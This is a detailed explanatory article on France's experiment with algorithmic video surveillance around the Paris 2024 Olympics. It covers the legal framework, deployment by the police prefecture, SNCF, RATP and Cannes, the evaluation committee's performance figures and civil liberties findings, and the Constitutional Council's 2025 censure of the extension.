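# The Paris 2024 experiment with algorithmic video surveillance: its use, its evaluation and its extensions

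## What the 2023 law allowed and how the software was used

Algorithmic video surveillance is software that automatically analyses surveillance camera images and alerts staff to chosen events. In May 2023 France authorised the police and a few other services to use it in real time, as an experiment linked to the 2024 Paris Olympic and Paralympic Games. The four operators that took part were the Paris police prefecture, the national railway SNCF, the Paris transport company RATP and the city of Cannes. They used it at concerts, football matches and festivals as well as at the Games. The authorisation ended on 31 March 2025. A first attempt to extend it failed that April, but two laws passed in 2026 prolonged the experiment, ultimately to 2030. Critics call the technology VSA, for *vidéosurveillance algorithmique*, while official texts usually refer to "algorithmic processing" of images.

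### From camera to alert

Operators want the software because they have far more cameras than their staff can watch. SNCF has about 70,000 cameras and a few dozen staff to monitor them, according to *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025), the report of the official evaluation committee chaired by Christian Vigouroux.

Before delivery, the supplier trains the software on many short video clips, each labelled to show whether a given situation, such as a person falling, occurs in it. The software then runs on the operator's servers and analyses live streams for the same situations. When it detects one, it sends an alert giving the camera, date, time and type of event. The software does not mark the part of the image that triggered the alert, so the agent at the screen has to find the cause. The agent then decides whether to dismiss the alert, look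 at neighbouring cameras or ask for a patrol.

Staff also have to configure each camera. They choose which events the software should look for, draw the zones of the image it should monitor (the "polygons"), and set thresholds such as the number of people per square metre. They then run the software on live images without acting on the alerts, and adjust the settings to cut false alarms. The camera must be fixed, because if it turns, a zone drawn on the image may drop out of view or cover something else. Most of Cannes's 997 cameras are mobile, and the city used the software on 17 cameras.

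### The legal frame

Such software was on sale in France well before 2023, and Nice, Marseille, Saint-Étienne and Valenciennes had all launched projects with it. In July 2022 the data protection authority, the CNIL, took the position that police could use it in public space only if a specific law authorised them to. Security failures at the Champions League final on 28 May 2022 had already led a government delegate and two Senate committees to recommend creating a legal basis in time for the Games.

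Article 10 of the Assemblée nationale et Sénat's *Loi no 2023-380 du 19 mai 2023* (2023), the law on the 2024 Games, allowed algorithmic processing only for the security of sporting, recreational or cultural events particularly exposed to terrorism or serious harm to people because of their attendance or circumstances. It covered the venues and their surroundings, public transport vehicles and premises, and the routes serving them. The national police, the gendarmerie, fire services, municipal police and the internal security services of SNCF and RATP could use the resulting alerts.

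A decree of 28 August 2023 set out the eight listed events:

- abandoned objects;
- the presence or use of weapons;
- a person or vehicle moving against the common direction of traffic;
- a person or vehicle entering, or present in, a forbidden or sensitive zone;
- a person on the ground after a fall;
- crowd movement;
- excessive crowd density;
- outbreaks of fire.

The list came from a national risk analysis for the Games. It also limited what the software could do. An operator could use the software to detect a bag lying on a platform, for example, but not to find its owner.

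Article 10 prohibited facial recognition, biometric identification and any automated link with other personal data files. An alert alone could not justify a prosecution or a decision about an individual. The public had to receive notice in advance, unless circumstances prevented it or notice would defeat the purpose. The decree limited data storage to twelve months and removed the right to object that people normally have under data protection law.

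Each use needed an order from the prefect, the state's representative in the department (in Paris, the prefect of police). The prefect had to give reasons, name the event and the perimeter, and keep the measure proportionate. An order could last at most one month.

Uses outside this framework remained unlawful unless a separate law authorised them. For example, a local authority may not use such software on its street cameras to detect illegal dumping (CNIL, 2024). The limit on purpose had some effect in practice. During the Olympic events at Versailles, the police prefecture suspected that someone was damaging optical cables, but it did not use the software to investigate because it doubted that the law allowed this. Staff reviewed the footage themselves and found that a stone marten was causing the damage.

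Deputies disagreed about how long the experiment should last. The bill before the National Assembly's law committee in March 2023 set the end date at 30 June 2025 (Breton, 2023, *Amendement No CL123*). *Amendement No CL61*, by Vicot, Saulignac and colleagues, would have limited the experiment to the Games, from 26 July to 8 September 2024. The committee rejected that amendment, and the final text set the end date at 31 March 2025, more than six months after the Paralympics closed.

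### Why the Constitutional Council upheld Article 10

Left-wing deputies referred the law to the Constitutional Council, which can strike down a law before promulgation. They objected to the experiment's long duration, to leaving the list of events to a decree, and to the effect on privacy, free movement and the right to demonstrate.

In *Décision n° 2023-850 DC du 17 mai 2023* (2023), the Conseil constitutionnel (Constitutional Council) conceded that systematic automated analysis considerably increases the number and precision of the facts that can be drawn from camera images, even though the software does not change how the images are collected. Such systems therefore need particular safeguards. The Council found enough of them in Article 10: the restriction to events at serious risk (a threat to property alone is not enough), the prefect's reasoned order, the possibility of an urgent application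 to a judge, public notice, the ban on biometrics and permanent human control.

Article 10 provided that a prefect "may" suspend or end an authorisation once the conditions for it were no longer met. The Constitutional Council attached one reservation, holding that this was compatible with the right to privacy only if the prefect was required to end the authorisation immediately.

It also stated that, when deciding whether to make the scheme permanent, Parliament would have to act on the evaluation's findings and weigh how well the software prevented breaches of public order against its effect on privacy. The Constitutional Council could then review the scheme's constitutionality again. The relevant paragraph concerns making the scheme permanent (*pérenniser* in French) and sets no explicit condition for another temporary extension.

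### Suppliers, cost and scale

The Interior Ministry had little time, so it bought finished products under one national contract instead of letting each operator choose. It opened the tender in August 2023 and announced the winners in December. Bidders' software had to detect intrusion, crowd movement and abnormal density, while detection of abandoned objects, weapons, falls and fires was optional. The national metrology laboratory tested five competing products on images the ministry had made for the tests. Technical quality counted for 60% of the score and price for 40%.

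The ministry narrowed the experiment further at this stage by excluding drone images, which Article 10 allowed, because it judged the technology immature. It also excluded software that keeps learning from the images it processes, so the products' intrinsic performance stayed the same from the first event to the last. The Comité d'évaluation thought these constraints may have discouraged firms with more sophisticated products.

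The ministry wanted several products tested, so it split the contract into three regional lots and a transport lot, and barred any company from ranking first in more than one region. Wintics won the Paris region and transport, Videtics won the lot containing the Riviera, and Chapvision won the rest of the country. Cannes was the only participant outside the Paris region. Wintics supplied three of the four operators and Chapvision's product never ran, so the experiment was still largely a test of one company's software.

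By 6 January 2025 the ministry had committed about €886,000 under the contract, and the other operators were required to repay their shares in full. The committee's figures break down as follows.

| Operator | Supplier | Most cameras at one time | Events, April to December 2024 | Funds committed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police prefecture | Wintics | about 190 | 14 | €222,000 |
| RATP | Wintics | 300 | 8 | €385,000 |
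| SNCF | Wintics | 300 | 7 | €238,000 |
| Cannes | Videtics | 17 | 4 | €41,000 |

The committee's total of about 800 cameras is the sum of these peaks. More cameras than that were used over time, since RATP alone rotated through 830 during the Olympics, choosing 250 to 300 every two or three days to follow the programme of events. SNCF's limit was partly financial, because each camera needed a licence and the price depended on the number of licences.

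SNCF and RATP used existing cameras and looked for only four of the listed events: intrusion, crowd movement, density and abandoned objects. The police prefecture mostly installed its own portable "tactical" cameras, which it could fix to a roof or balcony and which sent images over 4G. At the Porte de Versailles exhibition site, it connected to the venue operator's cameras.

### One authorisation, from signature to control room

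An operator first sent the CNIL a commitment to comply with the rules and an assessment of the effects on personal data. It could then configure the cameras under the supervision of an Interior Ministry official, without an order from the prefect. For the opening of the Olympics, RATP spent ten days on configuration, and the prefect of police signed the order on 25 July 2024, the day before the opening ceremony. Such orders followed a standard model and had to state the service in charge, the event, the perimeter, which of the listed events to detect, how the public would be informed and the duration.

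The prefecture published this order five days after signing it, when the software was already running. It blamed an internal malfunction at a very busy time and said it had made sure that this did not happen again. The Comité d'évaluation nonetheless concluded that the delay had impaired effective access to a judge. The Constitutional Council had relied on urgent applications to a judge as one of the safeguards, and these are of little use while an order is unpublished.

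Passengers could see posters about the experiment at station entrances and on platforms. The committee found such posters too discreet, often so small that even people who knew about the experiment missed them. SNCF's web page on the subject had 32 visitors during the Olympics.

RATP's alerts arrived in a dedicated room, because the company's security command post had no space for more screens. An agent who received one looked at the video stream, then at adjacent cameras for another angle. Agents settled doubtful cases in pairs. If the risk seemed real, they called the command post and reported which camera had triggered the alert and the type of event. The command post then decided whether to send station staff or a security team. RATP kept the images in this system for 24 hours. The police prefecture worked from separate consoles in its command centres and switched the software on three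 hours before an event and off two hours after it.

### A year of uses, and a small role at the Games

The police prefecture first tested the software's settings at a Depeche Mode concert at the Bercy arena on 3 March 2024, without acting on any alerts. Operational use began on 19 April with a Black Eyed Peas concert at the La Défense arena. SNCF ran the software around a match between Paris Saint-Germain and Lyon the same weekend. Deployments in May covered Taylor Swift's Paris concerts, the Cannes Film Festival and the Roland-Garros tennis tournament. RATP used the software for the street music festival of 21 June.

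During the Olympics, the software ran at 69 places, all in the Paris region: 46 for RATP, 12 for the police prefecture and 11 for SNCF. It played a smaller role than one might assume from the number of places. The police prefecture equipped fewer than ten cameras at most of its sites and tried detecting only one to three of the listed events there. It had trained fewer than ten video operators.

The calendar partly explains this. The decrees came out in August and October 2023 and the contracts followed in December, which left about four months for trials. Article 10 also limited the software to particular events, which prevented long adjustment beforehand. The police prefecture's early trials lasted less than three days each.

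The larger reason was the number of people on duty. Police from all over France and abroad, soldiers, private guards and volunteers filled the Olympic sites, and commanders who wanted to minimise risk preferred them to an experimental tool. At the Yves-du-Manoir stadium on 29 July, members of the Comité d'évaluation saw a camera pointed at a side entrance that police officers were already guarding. SNCF left the software off in the stations near the Stade de France, where it and the police had the most staff. The committee called it a paradox that the software proved less useful at the Games than at ordinary events, given that Parliament had used the Games to justify the experiment.

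The exception was the rowing and canoeing venue at Vaires-sur-Marne. There the police prefecture put cameras on masts to watch closed ground on the far bank of the Marne, an area too large for permanent patrols. Officers on bicycles followed up the alerts, and agents used drones to check what had triggered them.

The software stayed in use through the autumn. The police prefecture used it at 11 events between the Games and the end of December, including Paris Saint-Germain's matches against Atlético Madrid and Lyon, and New Year's Eve. Cannes used it at the NRJ Music Awards, the Nice–Cannes marathon and its Christmas market. It was last used at football matches in March 2025, after the evaluation committee had finished its work.

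### Is a silhouette biometric data?

The CNIL had already determined in 2022 that analysing images of people counts as processing personal data, even if the system destroys the images immediately. Whether the data are also *biometric* matters more, because European law forbids processing biometric data in principle and Article 10 forbids it outright. The Constitutional Council defined biometric data as data on a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics "that allow or confirm" that person's unique identification.

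The objection dates from the passage of the law. La Quadrature du Net (2023), the digital rights association that leads the campaign against VSA, published a submission in which five associations contested the article. The deputies who referred the law to the Constitutional Council argued that detecting some of the events would necessarily involve biometric data, despite the text's prohibition. On 3 June 2024, La Quadrature du Net's representatives told members of the evaluation committee that the software may be collecting people's silhouettes. The Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a civil liberties association, raised the same concern about gait. The technical record gives these concerns some support, since SNCF's system traced the outlines of people and objects while analysing a stream, although it deleted them immediately afterwards.

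Parliament answered this objection with the prohibition itself. The Council of State, which advises the government on bills, agreed, writing that the software would neither collect nor use biometric data. The Constitutional Council was more cautious. In May 2023 the ministry had not yet chosen any product, so there was no software to inspect, and the Constitutional Council left it to the government to ensure that each listed event could be detected without such data. Whoever wrote the decree therefore had to address the deputies' objection, and whether that was possible remained unresolved.

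The evaluation committee (Comité d'évaluation) was able to examine the actual products. Part 5.2.2 of its report found that the detection algorithm used no biometric data, nor even identifying details such as the colour of a garment, and that the listed events ruled out collecting data on gait or emotion. The committee also asked whether detecting a silhouette amounts to biometric processing, and whether agents may lawfully find the person again on other cameras after an alert. It acknowledged that the matter is contested and answered yes "at this stage". This answers the question about lawfulness, but the committee gave no separate argument about silhouettes.

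The committee has the better case if "unique identification" means matching a body to a known person, because the outline disappears immediately and the system doesn't compare it with any file. La Quadrature du Net has the stronger one if it is enough to single out a body in a crowd so that an agent can follow it from camera to camera. The committee accepted that agents could do this, but treated it as ordinary video surveillance because a human decides to follow the person and does the tracking.

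The operators SNCF and RATP stayed well within the law's limits. They belonged to a European research programme, Prevent, whose software searches for the owner of an abandoned bag by the colour of their clothes and their general shape. The programme's partners regard this as non-biometric, but the two companies cancelled the operational tests they had planned for 2024 because Article 10 did not provide for searching for a person by appearance and they could test only the products chosen under the national contract.

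## What the evaluation committee found

Article 10 required the government to send Parliament an evaluation three months before the experiment ended. An October 2023 decree gave the task to a committee with an independent chair and two groups of members. The thirteen independent members were two deputies, two senators, two data protection specialists chosen by the CNIL, two technology specialists chosen by the Academy of Technologies, four people proposed by the chair for their knowledge of civil liberties, and the mayor of a town that had not taken part. The other ten represented users and public authorities, including the prefect of police, SNCF, RATP and Cannes. Both groups approved the chapter on technical performance, so the operators helped decide how their own results were judged. Only the independent members gave a view on how well the public had been informed.

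Four deputies had persuaded the National Assembly's law committee that the report should be published online as well as sent to Parliament (Belluco, Regol and colleagues, 2023, *Amendement no CL201*). One of them, Sandra Regol, later joined the evaluation committee.

The decree set three subjects for the evaluation: the software's technical performance, its operational effects, and its impact on security and civil liberties, including how the public saw that impact. The Comité d'évaluation started work in February 2024 and met every month. It made fifteen visits during the Olympics and Paralympics, and others before and after. It heard from the interior minister, the president of the CNIL, the suppliers Wintics and Videtics, and two associations. It also commissioned a survey from the polling firm Verian.

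The operators supplied the performance figures, and each devised its own way of counting. The committee set its list of indicators on 25 July 2024, the day before the opening ceremony. The police prefecture kept no statistics during the Olympics, saying its officers were not yet used to the tool.

The committee acknowledged that its evidence was limited. It had about nine months, and for most of that time operators were still configuring the software and learning to use it. Nearly all its evidence concerned Wintics's product. Early in the Olympics, the police prefecture failed to tell it in time about some of the sites, including Versailles. The committee concluded that the experiment could not establish whether AI is useful in video surveillance generally.

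### Correct alerts and missed events

Detection software can raise an alert when there is no real event (a false positive), which wastes an agent's time, or it can miss a real event (a false negative). Judging the software properly requires knowing how often each occurs.

RATP's figures for abandoned objects during the Olympics show the difficulty. The software sent 193 alerts, of which RATP counted 42 as correct and 151 as false:

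share of correct alerts = 42 / (42 + 151) = 42 / 193 ≈ 22%

The share of abandoned objects that the software detected is a different fraction:

share of events detected = 42 / (42 + missed objects)

Nobody knows how many abandoned objects the software missed. The 193 alerts are compatible with a detection rate of 70%, if passengers left 60 objects in view of the cameras, or of 10%, if they left 420. To find out, agents would have had to watch all the video streams, or at least a sample, and note every abandoned object themselves. The committee asked for sampling several times, but only some operators did any, and only occasionally.

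SNCF compared its incident reports with the software's alerts and found that the software had missed no events on the cameras and at the times concerned. On 30 July 2024, for example, there was crowding at the Gare de Lyon, but none of the cameras set to detect density had a view of it. The comparison covers only reported incidents. At Vaires-sur-Marne, the software detected two police patrols entering the monitored zone. The committee asked whether there had been others, and the prefecture checked and found none. This is encouraging, but it is based on only two events.

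The committee would also have liked staff to test the software by deliberately leaving a bag or entering a closed area and checking whether it raised an alert. RATP declined to test crowd movement with its own staff in a closed station because it was unsure that the law allowed it. Restricting the software to real public events protected the public from wider use but made the software harder to evaluate.

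A low number of false alerts is not necessarily a good sign. To spare their agents too many alerts, operators often set high thresholds, such as more than ten people at a density above five per square metre. This reduces false alerts but can also increase missed events.

### Results for the eight listed events

The table gives the counts the operators supplied and the shares calculated from them. The periods and counting methods vary, so small differences between operators mean little.

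| Listed event | Operator and period | Alerts | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | RATP, Olympics | 1,546 | 1,222 | 79% |
| Intrusion | SNCF, six events | 893 | 660 | 74% |
| Wrong direction | Police prefecture, Paralympics | 21 | 21 | 100% |
| Crowd density | RATP, Olympics | 346 | 305 | 88% |
| Crowd density | Police prefecture, Paralympics | 401 | 359 | 90% |
| Crowd density | SNCF, Olympics | 5 | 5 | 100% |
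| Crowd movement | Police prefecture, Paralympics | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| Abandoned objects | RATP, Olympics | 193 | 42 | 22% |
| Abandoned objects | SNCF, six events | 629 | 206 | 33% |
| Fire | Police prefecture, Paralympics | 7 | 4 | 57% |
| Firearms | Cannes | no count | no count | – |
| Person on the ground | Police prefecture, Cannes | no count | no count | – |

The Comité d'évaluation judged the software broadly satisfactory for intrusion, direction of movement and crowd density. Most intrusion errors came from perspective. In a flat image, the head and chest of someone standing on a platform can overlap the track, so the software signals a person on the rails. Shadows and reflections also caused false alerts, as did branches, animals and insects at Vaires-sur-Marne. The software undercounted tightly packed people when measuring density, and it worked poorly if the camera was too close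 to capture whole bodies. It was generally more reliable in station corridors than in the open, and much less reliable at night.

The report lists crowd movement among the events for which detection was satisfactory and, a few pages later, among those for which results were uncertain. The second judgement fits the evidence better. RATP had set the speed threshold so high that it received no alerts during the Olympics and only one before them, at a Taylor Swift concert. SNCF recorded two alerts, and Cannes recorded none during its film festival. The software could also flag groups of people who were merely walking in the same direction.

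Results for abandoned objects were uneven. The software could not recognise people, so it could not tell an owner from a passer-by, and a bag no longer counted as abandoned if a stranger stood next to it. It worked best when the area around the object was empty, which is rare in a station. It also sometimes classified people who were sitting or standing still, notably homeless people, as objects. SNCF counted 270 alerts during the Olympics, of which 168 were false. Station furniture caused 94 of the false alerts, and puddles, reflections and light caused 35. Of the 102 correct alerts, 81 were for cleaning and maintenance equipment, leaving 21 that were relevant.

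SNCF also stated that more than 80% of its 989 alerts during the Olympics were correct, but its other figures contradict this. That rate would require at least 685 correct intrusion alerts at the Olympics alone, and SNCF counted only 660 across all six events.

Only Cannes tried to detect firearms, because Wintics considered its product not good enough for this. At the film festival in May, people stretching out an arm or scratching their nose set off alerts, while some police officers' guns, held close to the body, did not. By the Christmas market, the city had placed its cameras lower and adjusted the settings, and the software detected the weapons of soldiers on patrol, but bag straps and pushchairs still caused false alerts.

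The committee found the results for fires and fallen persons very poor. Vehicle lights, illuminated signs and fountains at sunrise triggered false fire alerts. The police prefecture dropped detection of fallen persons after the configuration phase because the software could not distinguish a person from any object of similar size. In Cannes, the software classified the pavement as a person on the ground.

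Cannes was also the clearest case of overload. The software produced 37,194 alerts during the film festival, with one police officer on duty per shift. Officers processed 25,639 of them, and none of these required anyone to go to the scene. Staff told the committee that later events went better after the city and Videtics chose more suitable cameras and raised the thresholds, but the city gave no comparable count to confirm this. During the marathon, the software had the permitted direction of travel reversed, and Videtics did not fix it in time.

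### Few interventions

The committee described the software's operational value as "limited but real". It called the number of interventions that would not have happened without the software extremely low for the technical and financial means deployed. The police prefecture had one, for an intrusion at Vaires-sur-Marne. SNCF had seven, six for intrusions and one for an abandoned object at the Gare du Nord, where it set up a security perimeter and brought in a dog team. Cannes sent officers out once, over a weapon at the Christmas market's funfair that turned out to be a blunt katana won as a prize.

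The committee found that agents passed 62 cases to the security command post for further checks, and that staff intervened in a few of them. RATP had claimed all 62 as "operational interventions" based directly on alerts. During the Olympics, agents forwarded 14 of the 1,569 correct alerts. The police prefecture reported that 55 detections at the Paralympics had led its command room to take some action, a category that evidently covers much more than sending a patrol.

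SNCF's share of the contract comes to about €34,000 for each of its seven interventions, though this is a crude measure. In one of them, a person on the Eurostar tracks at the Gare du Nord had gone under a locomotive, and an accident there could have killed someone and stopped trains to London for hours. The committee also pointed out that checking an alert can be useful even if nobody has to go to the scene.

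The heavy police presence explains much of the low count, because officers on the spot would have noticed dangerous crowding without an alert. No density alert led to an intervention. SNCF left the software off in stations where nobody could reach a person crossing the tracks within a few minutes, because help would have come too late. The software is therefore useful where there are too few staff to watch the whole area but enough to respond. The operators argued, plausibly, that ordinary days fit this description better than the Games did, but the experiment, which was confined to special events, could not test this.

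### Staff, passengers and the survey

Staff mostly liked the software. Five of the six SNCF video agents who answered an internal poll wanted the trials to continue, and RATP's agents were enthusiastic. At the police prefecture, one agent told the committee that the software was "perhaps the future, not the present". Many staff wanted broader uses, such as detecting fights or unlicensed street sellers. Their interest in detecting abandoned objects is understandable despite the poor results, since SNCF has to set up a security perimeter around some 14,000 such objects a year, and an early alert may help it find the owner before it has to do so.

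This support is less reliable as evidence because the operators had invested in the project and some had made up their minds early. In September 2024, four months before the report came out, Laurent Nuñez, the prefect of police and a member of the committee's user group, told deputies that he was very much in favour of renewing the experiment.

Few people exercised their data rights. SNCF received 11 requests and was able to satisfy three. RATP received three requests for access, and Cannes none. The committee thought that people either had not noticed the small posters or did not feel concerned. Students from Sciences Po interviewed 40 SNCF passengers and found that many had trouble telling this software from facial recognition.

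Verian surveyed a representative sample of 1,005 people online in early December 2024 and ran three focus groups in Paris and Marseille. In the survey, 81% favoured AI cameras that detect risky situations without recognising anyone, but 62% expected such cameras to make general surveillance commonplace, 59% feared misuse and 54% feared discrimination. When asked about priorities for public safety, 38% chose more police on the streets and 18% chose investment in AI video.

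The committee took the survey results as general support with reservations. However, 76% of respondents also approved of AI cameras that recognise a particular person, which the law forbids, and only one in five said they knew precisely what the experiment was. The survey is therefore better evidence of goodwill towards security cameras than of informed consent to this scheme.

### The verdict on civil liberties

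The Comité d'évaluation concluded that the scheme, as it stood, did not infringe civil liberties in its design or use. It found no use outside the authorised events and purposes, no excessive storage of images and no discriminatory choice of sites. RATP, for example, had selected stations because they served a venue or connected several lines. The committee considered that operators had followed the procedures satisfactorily, apart from the late publication of the order for the opening of the Olympics. It also accepted that the software did not process biometric data, despite the associations' objections.

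The committee could check storage periods and sites directly, so its findings on these are firmer than those on deterrence. It found no sign of a deterrent effect on people's movements, nor of the positive effect that SNCF claimed, but it had much less evidence here and relied partly on the Verian survey. Its reasoning on the European AI regulation is also open to challenge. It thought the software probably fell outside the "high-risk" category because it merely improved the result of a human activity already carried out, but in practice the software raises an alert before a human looks.

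The committee warned that an operator could misuse the software by drawing detection zones around a particular section of a stadium crowd, or by exploiting its tendency to flag homeless people. It also warned that experiments can accustom the public to surveillance, a danger the CNIL had raised years earlier. It said that some local authorities and private bodies were still using such software outside the law, and it wanted this stopped.

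The committee refused to choose between ending the experiment, extending it and making it permanent, calling this a political decision outside its remit. Instead, it asked Parliament to consider whether prefects should have to publish their orders 48 hours before an event, as the Defender of Rights (the independent authority that protects individual rights) had proposed, and whether the law should stop allowing the software to detect fires and fallen people. It also asked whether the law should allow searches by the colour of a person's clothes, and whether abandoning the software would noticeably reduce security, given how few events it covered.

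### Other readings of the same evidence

*Les libertés à l'épreuve des JO* (Dumortier, 2026), by a legal adviser to the national human rights commission (CNCDH), reports that both the evaluation committee and the parliamentarians who reviewed the Games' security found that the software had made no significant contribution to its success. The parliamentary review, *Bilan des jeux olympiques et paralympiques dans le domaine de la sécurité* (Martineau and Peu, 2025), was conducted for the National Assembly's law committee. It identified the massive human presence as the decisive factor, according to *Prolonger l'expérimentation de la VSA est inefficace et liberticide !*, a written question by the deputy Abdelkader Lahmar. *Les libertés à l'épreuve des grands événements* (CNCDH, 2025), an opinion the commission adopted unanimously on 14 October 2025, likewise describes an unprecedented security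 operation with a very strong police presence, in which the software was one element among several.

The accounts differ more on whether operators respected the safeguards. The evaluation committee reported only one late order and considered the public notices lawful, though too discreet. According to an amendment that opponents of the software tabled in the Assemblée nationale, the Martineau and Peu review reported that the public often received no advance notice and that prefects published several orders too late, some after the software was already running. If that is right, the committee's finding on procedure was too generous, and more than once people lost the chance to go to court.

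La Quadrature du Net had objected to the evaluation itself when it met the committee in June 2024. It complained that a "sandbox" approach took the assessment outside the framework of fundamental rights, and urged the committee to consider the software's usefulness, cost and social effects as well as its technical performance. It expected that accepting this software would prepare the way for facial and emotion recognition. The association explained in its *Bilan activités 2024* (2025) that it had put most of its energy into a public campaign because political decisions had proved so hard to influence.

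The Ligue des droits de l'Homme, which the committee heard in January 2025, added the practical objections that agents might wait for the software's alerts instead of looking for danger themselves, and that authorities might use it as a reason to put fewer people on the ground. The committee reproduced both associations' notes in an annex and addressed some of their points, including the poor return on the money spent. Consistent with its remit, it did not assess their main objection, the ratchet effect, which it regarded as a matter for future political choices.

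After the experiment ended, La Quadrature du Net called it a series of failures in a July 2025 post relayed by Ground News (2025). An amendment in the Assemblée nationale cites the alerts about homeless people as proof that the software does not work. The figures support this criticism for abandoned objects, fires and fallen people, but not for intrusion. About three in four intrusion alerts were correct, and intrusion accounted for nearly all the interventions.

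The Senate's law committee drew a different conclusion from the same weak results. *Bilan de la mise en œuvre de la loi*, by its rapporteurs Dumont and de La Gontrie (2025), was published on 19 February. The Senate's summary describes the results as too limited and fragmentary to justify either making the software permanent or abandoning it. Its reasons for extending the experiment include the users' unanimous support and the evaluation committee's finding on civil liberties. The senators saw the inconclusive trial as a reason to continue testing, but La Quadrature du Net held that the state had to show that the surveillance was necessary before using it, and that the trial's failure to show this was a reason to stop.

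## The first extension and why it was struck down

Eight days before the senators published their recommendation, the National Assembly voted to extend the experiment to the end of 2027. It did so by amending a bill on transport security that Philippe Tabarot had tabled in December 2023, when he was a senator. On 24 April 2025 the Constitutional Council struck down the extension because it had no link with the original bill. Real-time use of the software then had no legal basis until March 2026.

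### A dispute before the Games

Tabarot's bill was controversial well before the amendment. The Senate passed it in February 2024, and the Assembly's law committee was due to examine it on 15 May. *Proposed law on algorithmic video surveillance* (2024), a statement by the French think tank Renaissance Numérique, warned that day that the bill would extend the experiment until 2027. Operators had been using the software at real events for less than a month, and nobody had evaluated it.

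The 2027 date probably belonged to a different scheme. La Quadrature du Net's *Note sur l’article 9 de la proposition de loi* (2024), sent to deputies that November, describes Article 9 of the bill as a new experiment in which software would analyse video in response to judicial requests. The think tank also wrote of "a new form" of algorithmic video surveillance. On this reading, Article 9 would have created a second experiment alongside the one in the Games law, which would still have ended on 31 March 2025.

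The dissolution of the National Assembly on 9 June 2024 halted the bill. UTPF (2025), the trade association of public transport operators, says it pressed ministers that September to bring the bill back. It was mainly worried about ticket inspectors' body cameras, whose own temporary legal basis was about to expire on 1 October. The law committee adopted the bill on 27 November. According to the deputy Philippe Latombe, the committee's members had agreed to leave the Games experiment aside until every deputy had received the evaluation report.

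### The amendment of February 2025

The government tabled its extension in the Assemblée nationale's *Amendement no 237 (Rect)* (2025), dated 6 February. It would change two dates in Article 10 of the Games law, moving the end of the experiment from 31 March 2025 to 31 December 2027 and requiring a new evaluation by 30 September 2027. It left the listed events and the restriction to exposed public events unchanged. Pauget's *Amendement no 211 (Rect)* (2025) proposed the same text with the same explanation.

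The government argued that the software had proved relevant for some of the listed events, but that SNCF and RATP had received it only in spring 2024 and had not had time to reorganise their work around the alerts. Tabarot, by then transport minister, defended the amendment to his own former bill on 11 February, arguing that the Olympic period had been too short to test the technology fully (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu intégral, 2e séance du mardi 11 février 2025*, 2025). Pauget added that senior Interior Ministry officials wanted to try it in normal conditions, without the exceptional police numbers of the Games.

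This was a reasonable case for more testing, but the amendment only partly addressed it, because it would still have confined the software to special events. *Amendement no 171 (Rect)* (Le Fur, Hetzel and colleagues, 2025) would have allowed the software in stations and vehicles even when there was no event, with an earlier end date of 31 March 2027. It cited the software's "operational success" at the Games as justification, which is hard to reconcile with the evaluation committee's findings. Le Fur, Hetzel and colleagues withdrew the amendment at the government's request.

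Opponents first tried and failed to repeal Article 10. Sandra Regol, who had sat on the evaluation committee, complained that most deputies had not had a chance to read its report and said the money would be better spent on staff whom passengers could talk to. Élisa Martin said the software did not work. Arthur Delaporte objected that the government had provided neither an impact assessment nor an opinion from the Council of State.

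Latombe voted against repeal but also opposed the extension. He said that moving the end date would preserve a list of events that the evaluation report had suggested changing. He also warned the minister that the Constitutional Council might treat the amendment as a legislative rider, and that the government might then have to wait months or years for another chance. The chair allowed only two speakers to respond to the amendment, because the Assembly still had dozens of others to get through that evening. Deputies then adopted the extension.

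A joint committee of deputies and senators agreed on a final text on 6 March. The Senate approved it on 17 March and the Assembly the next day, with the extension to 2027 now in Article 15. Members of Parliament referred the law to the Constitutional Council on 24 and 27 March. The experiment therefore expired on 31 March while the Council was still reviewing the extension.

### What counts as a rider

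Under Article 45 of the Constitution, an amendment at first reading must have at least an indirect link to the bill. The Constitutional Council checks this by comparing the amendment with the provisions of the bill as originally tabled in the first chamber. A match with the bill's title is not enough. Articles added later do not count either, since otherwise one unrelated amendment could be used to justify another.

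Adding unrelated measures to a bill is understandably tempting. In the law committee's debate on the transport bill, the deputy Sébastien Huyghe urged colleagues to include every useful provision because nobody knew when the next suitable bill would come (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 22*, 2024). He was speaking about private security guards, but the government faced the same problem with the video experiment, which had seven weeks left when the Assembly voted.

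The rule concerns how a provision entered the law, not its merits, so Parliament can pass the same provision again in a bill to which it is relevant. Riders are common. In its January 2024 decision on the immigration law, the Conseil constitutionnel struck down 32 of 86 articles as riders, which its annual report for 2024 describes as the most discussed part of the decision.

### Decision 2025-878 DC, step by step

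According to Levain's *Contribution extérieure* (2025), a legal submission for La Quadrature du Net, the Council set out the general rule in paragraph 78 of its decision and applied it to the video experiment in paragraph 137.

Tabarot's bill mainly concerned the people who keep order on public transport. It gave SNCF and RATP security staff wider powers to search passengers, turn people away from stations and act in the streets just outside. Other articles dealt with municipal police officers' access to trains and with inspectors' body cameras.

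The amendment changed the end date of an experiment created by the law on the Games. The experiment's purpose was to protect public events, and transport operators were only some of its users. The Council found no link, even indirect, between the amendment and the bill, and struck down Article 15 as a rider.

SNCF and RATP had run most of the experiment, measured by either the number of sites at the Olympics or the money committed, and it had taken place largely in stations. If an indirect link is enough, it seems odd to rule that a bill on transport security had no such link to the experiment.

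The amendment extended the whole experiment, not just its use on public transport. It therefore also covered police cameras at concert halls and Cannes's cameras at its film festival. The amendment by Le Fur and colleagues would have been easier to link to the bill, because it made everyday safety on public transport a purpose in its own right, although it too would have prolonged the rest of the scheme.

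Article 9 is only weakly linked to the experiment. Both concerned automated video analysis, but Article 9 dealt with searching recorded images for criminal inquiries, while the experiment used live alerts to prevent incidents, and the two have separate legal bases.

The Council's treatment of other riders in the same decision suggests that it was applying a strict test generally. UTPF reports that the Council also struck down articles that would have let SNCF security staff carry electric stun guns, created a national telephone number for passengers to report safety problems, and allowed transport companies to file complaints on behalf of their employees. All three have more to do with transport security than crowd monitoring at a concert does. The objection therefore has some merit as a criticism of how strict the test was, but the Council did not single out the video experiment.

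### What the Council left open

The Council did not decide whether an extension would be constitutional in a suitable bill. It also did not decide whether the trial's weak results justified more surveillance, whether the safeguards were still sufficient, or whether nearly three more years was too long.

Article 13 of the same law would have let school bus operators in Mayotte, a French territory in the Indian Ocean, film the public road with cameras mounted on their vehicles. The Council rejected this article on its substance, citing the right to privacy and the principle that policing powers belong to public authorities. Moving it to another bill would therefore not have fixed it, whereas the video extension only needed a different bill to overcome the April ruling.

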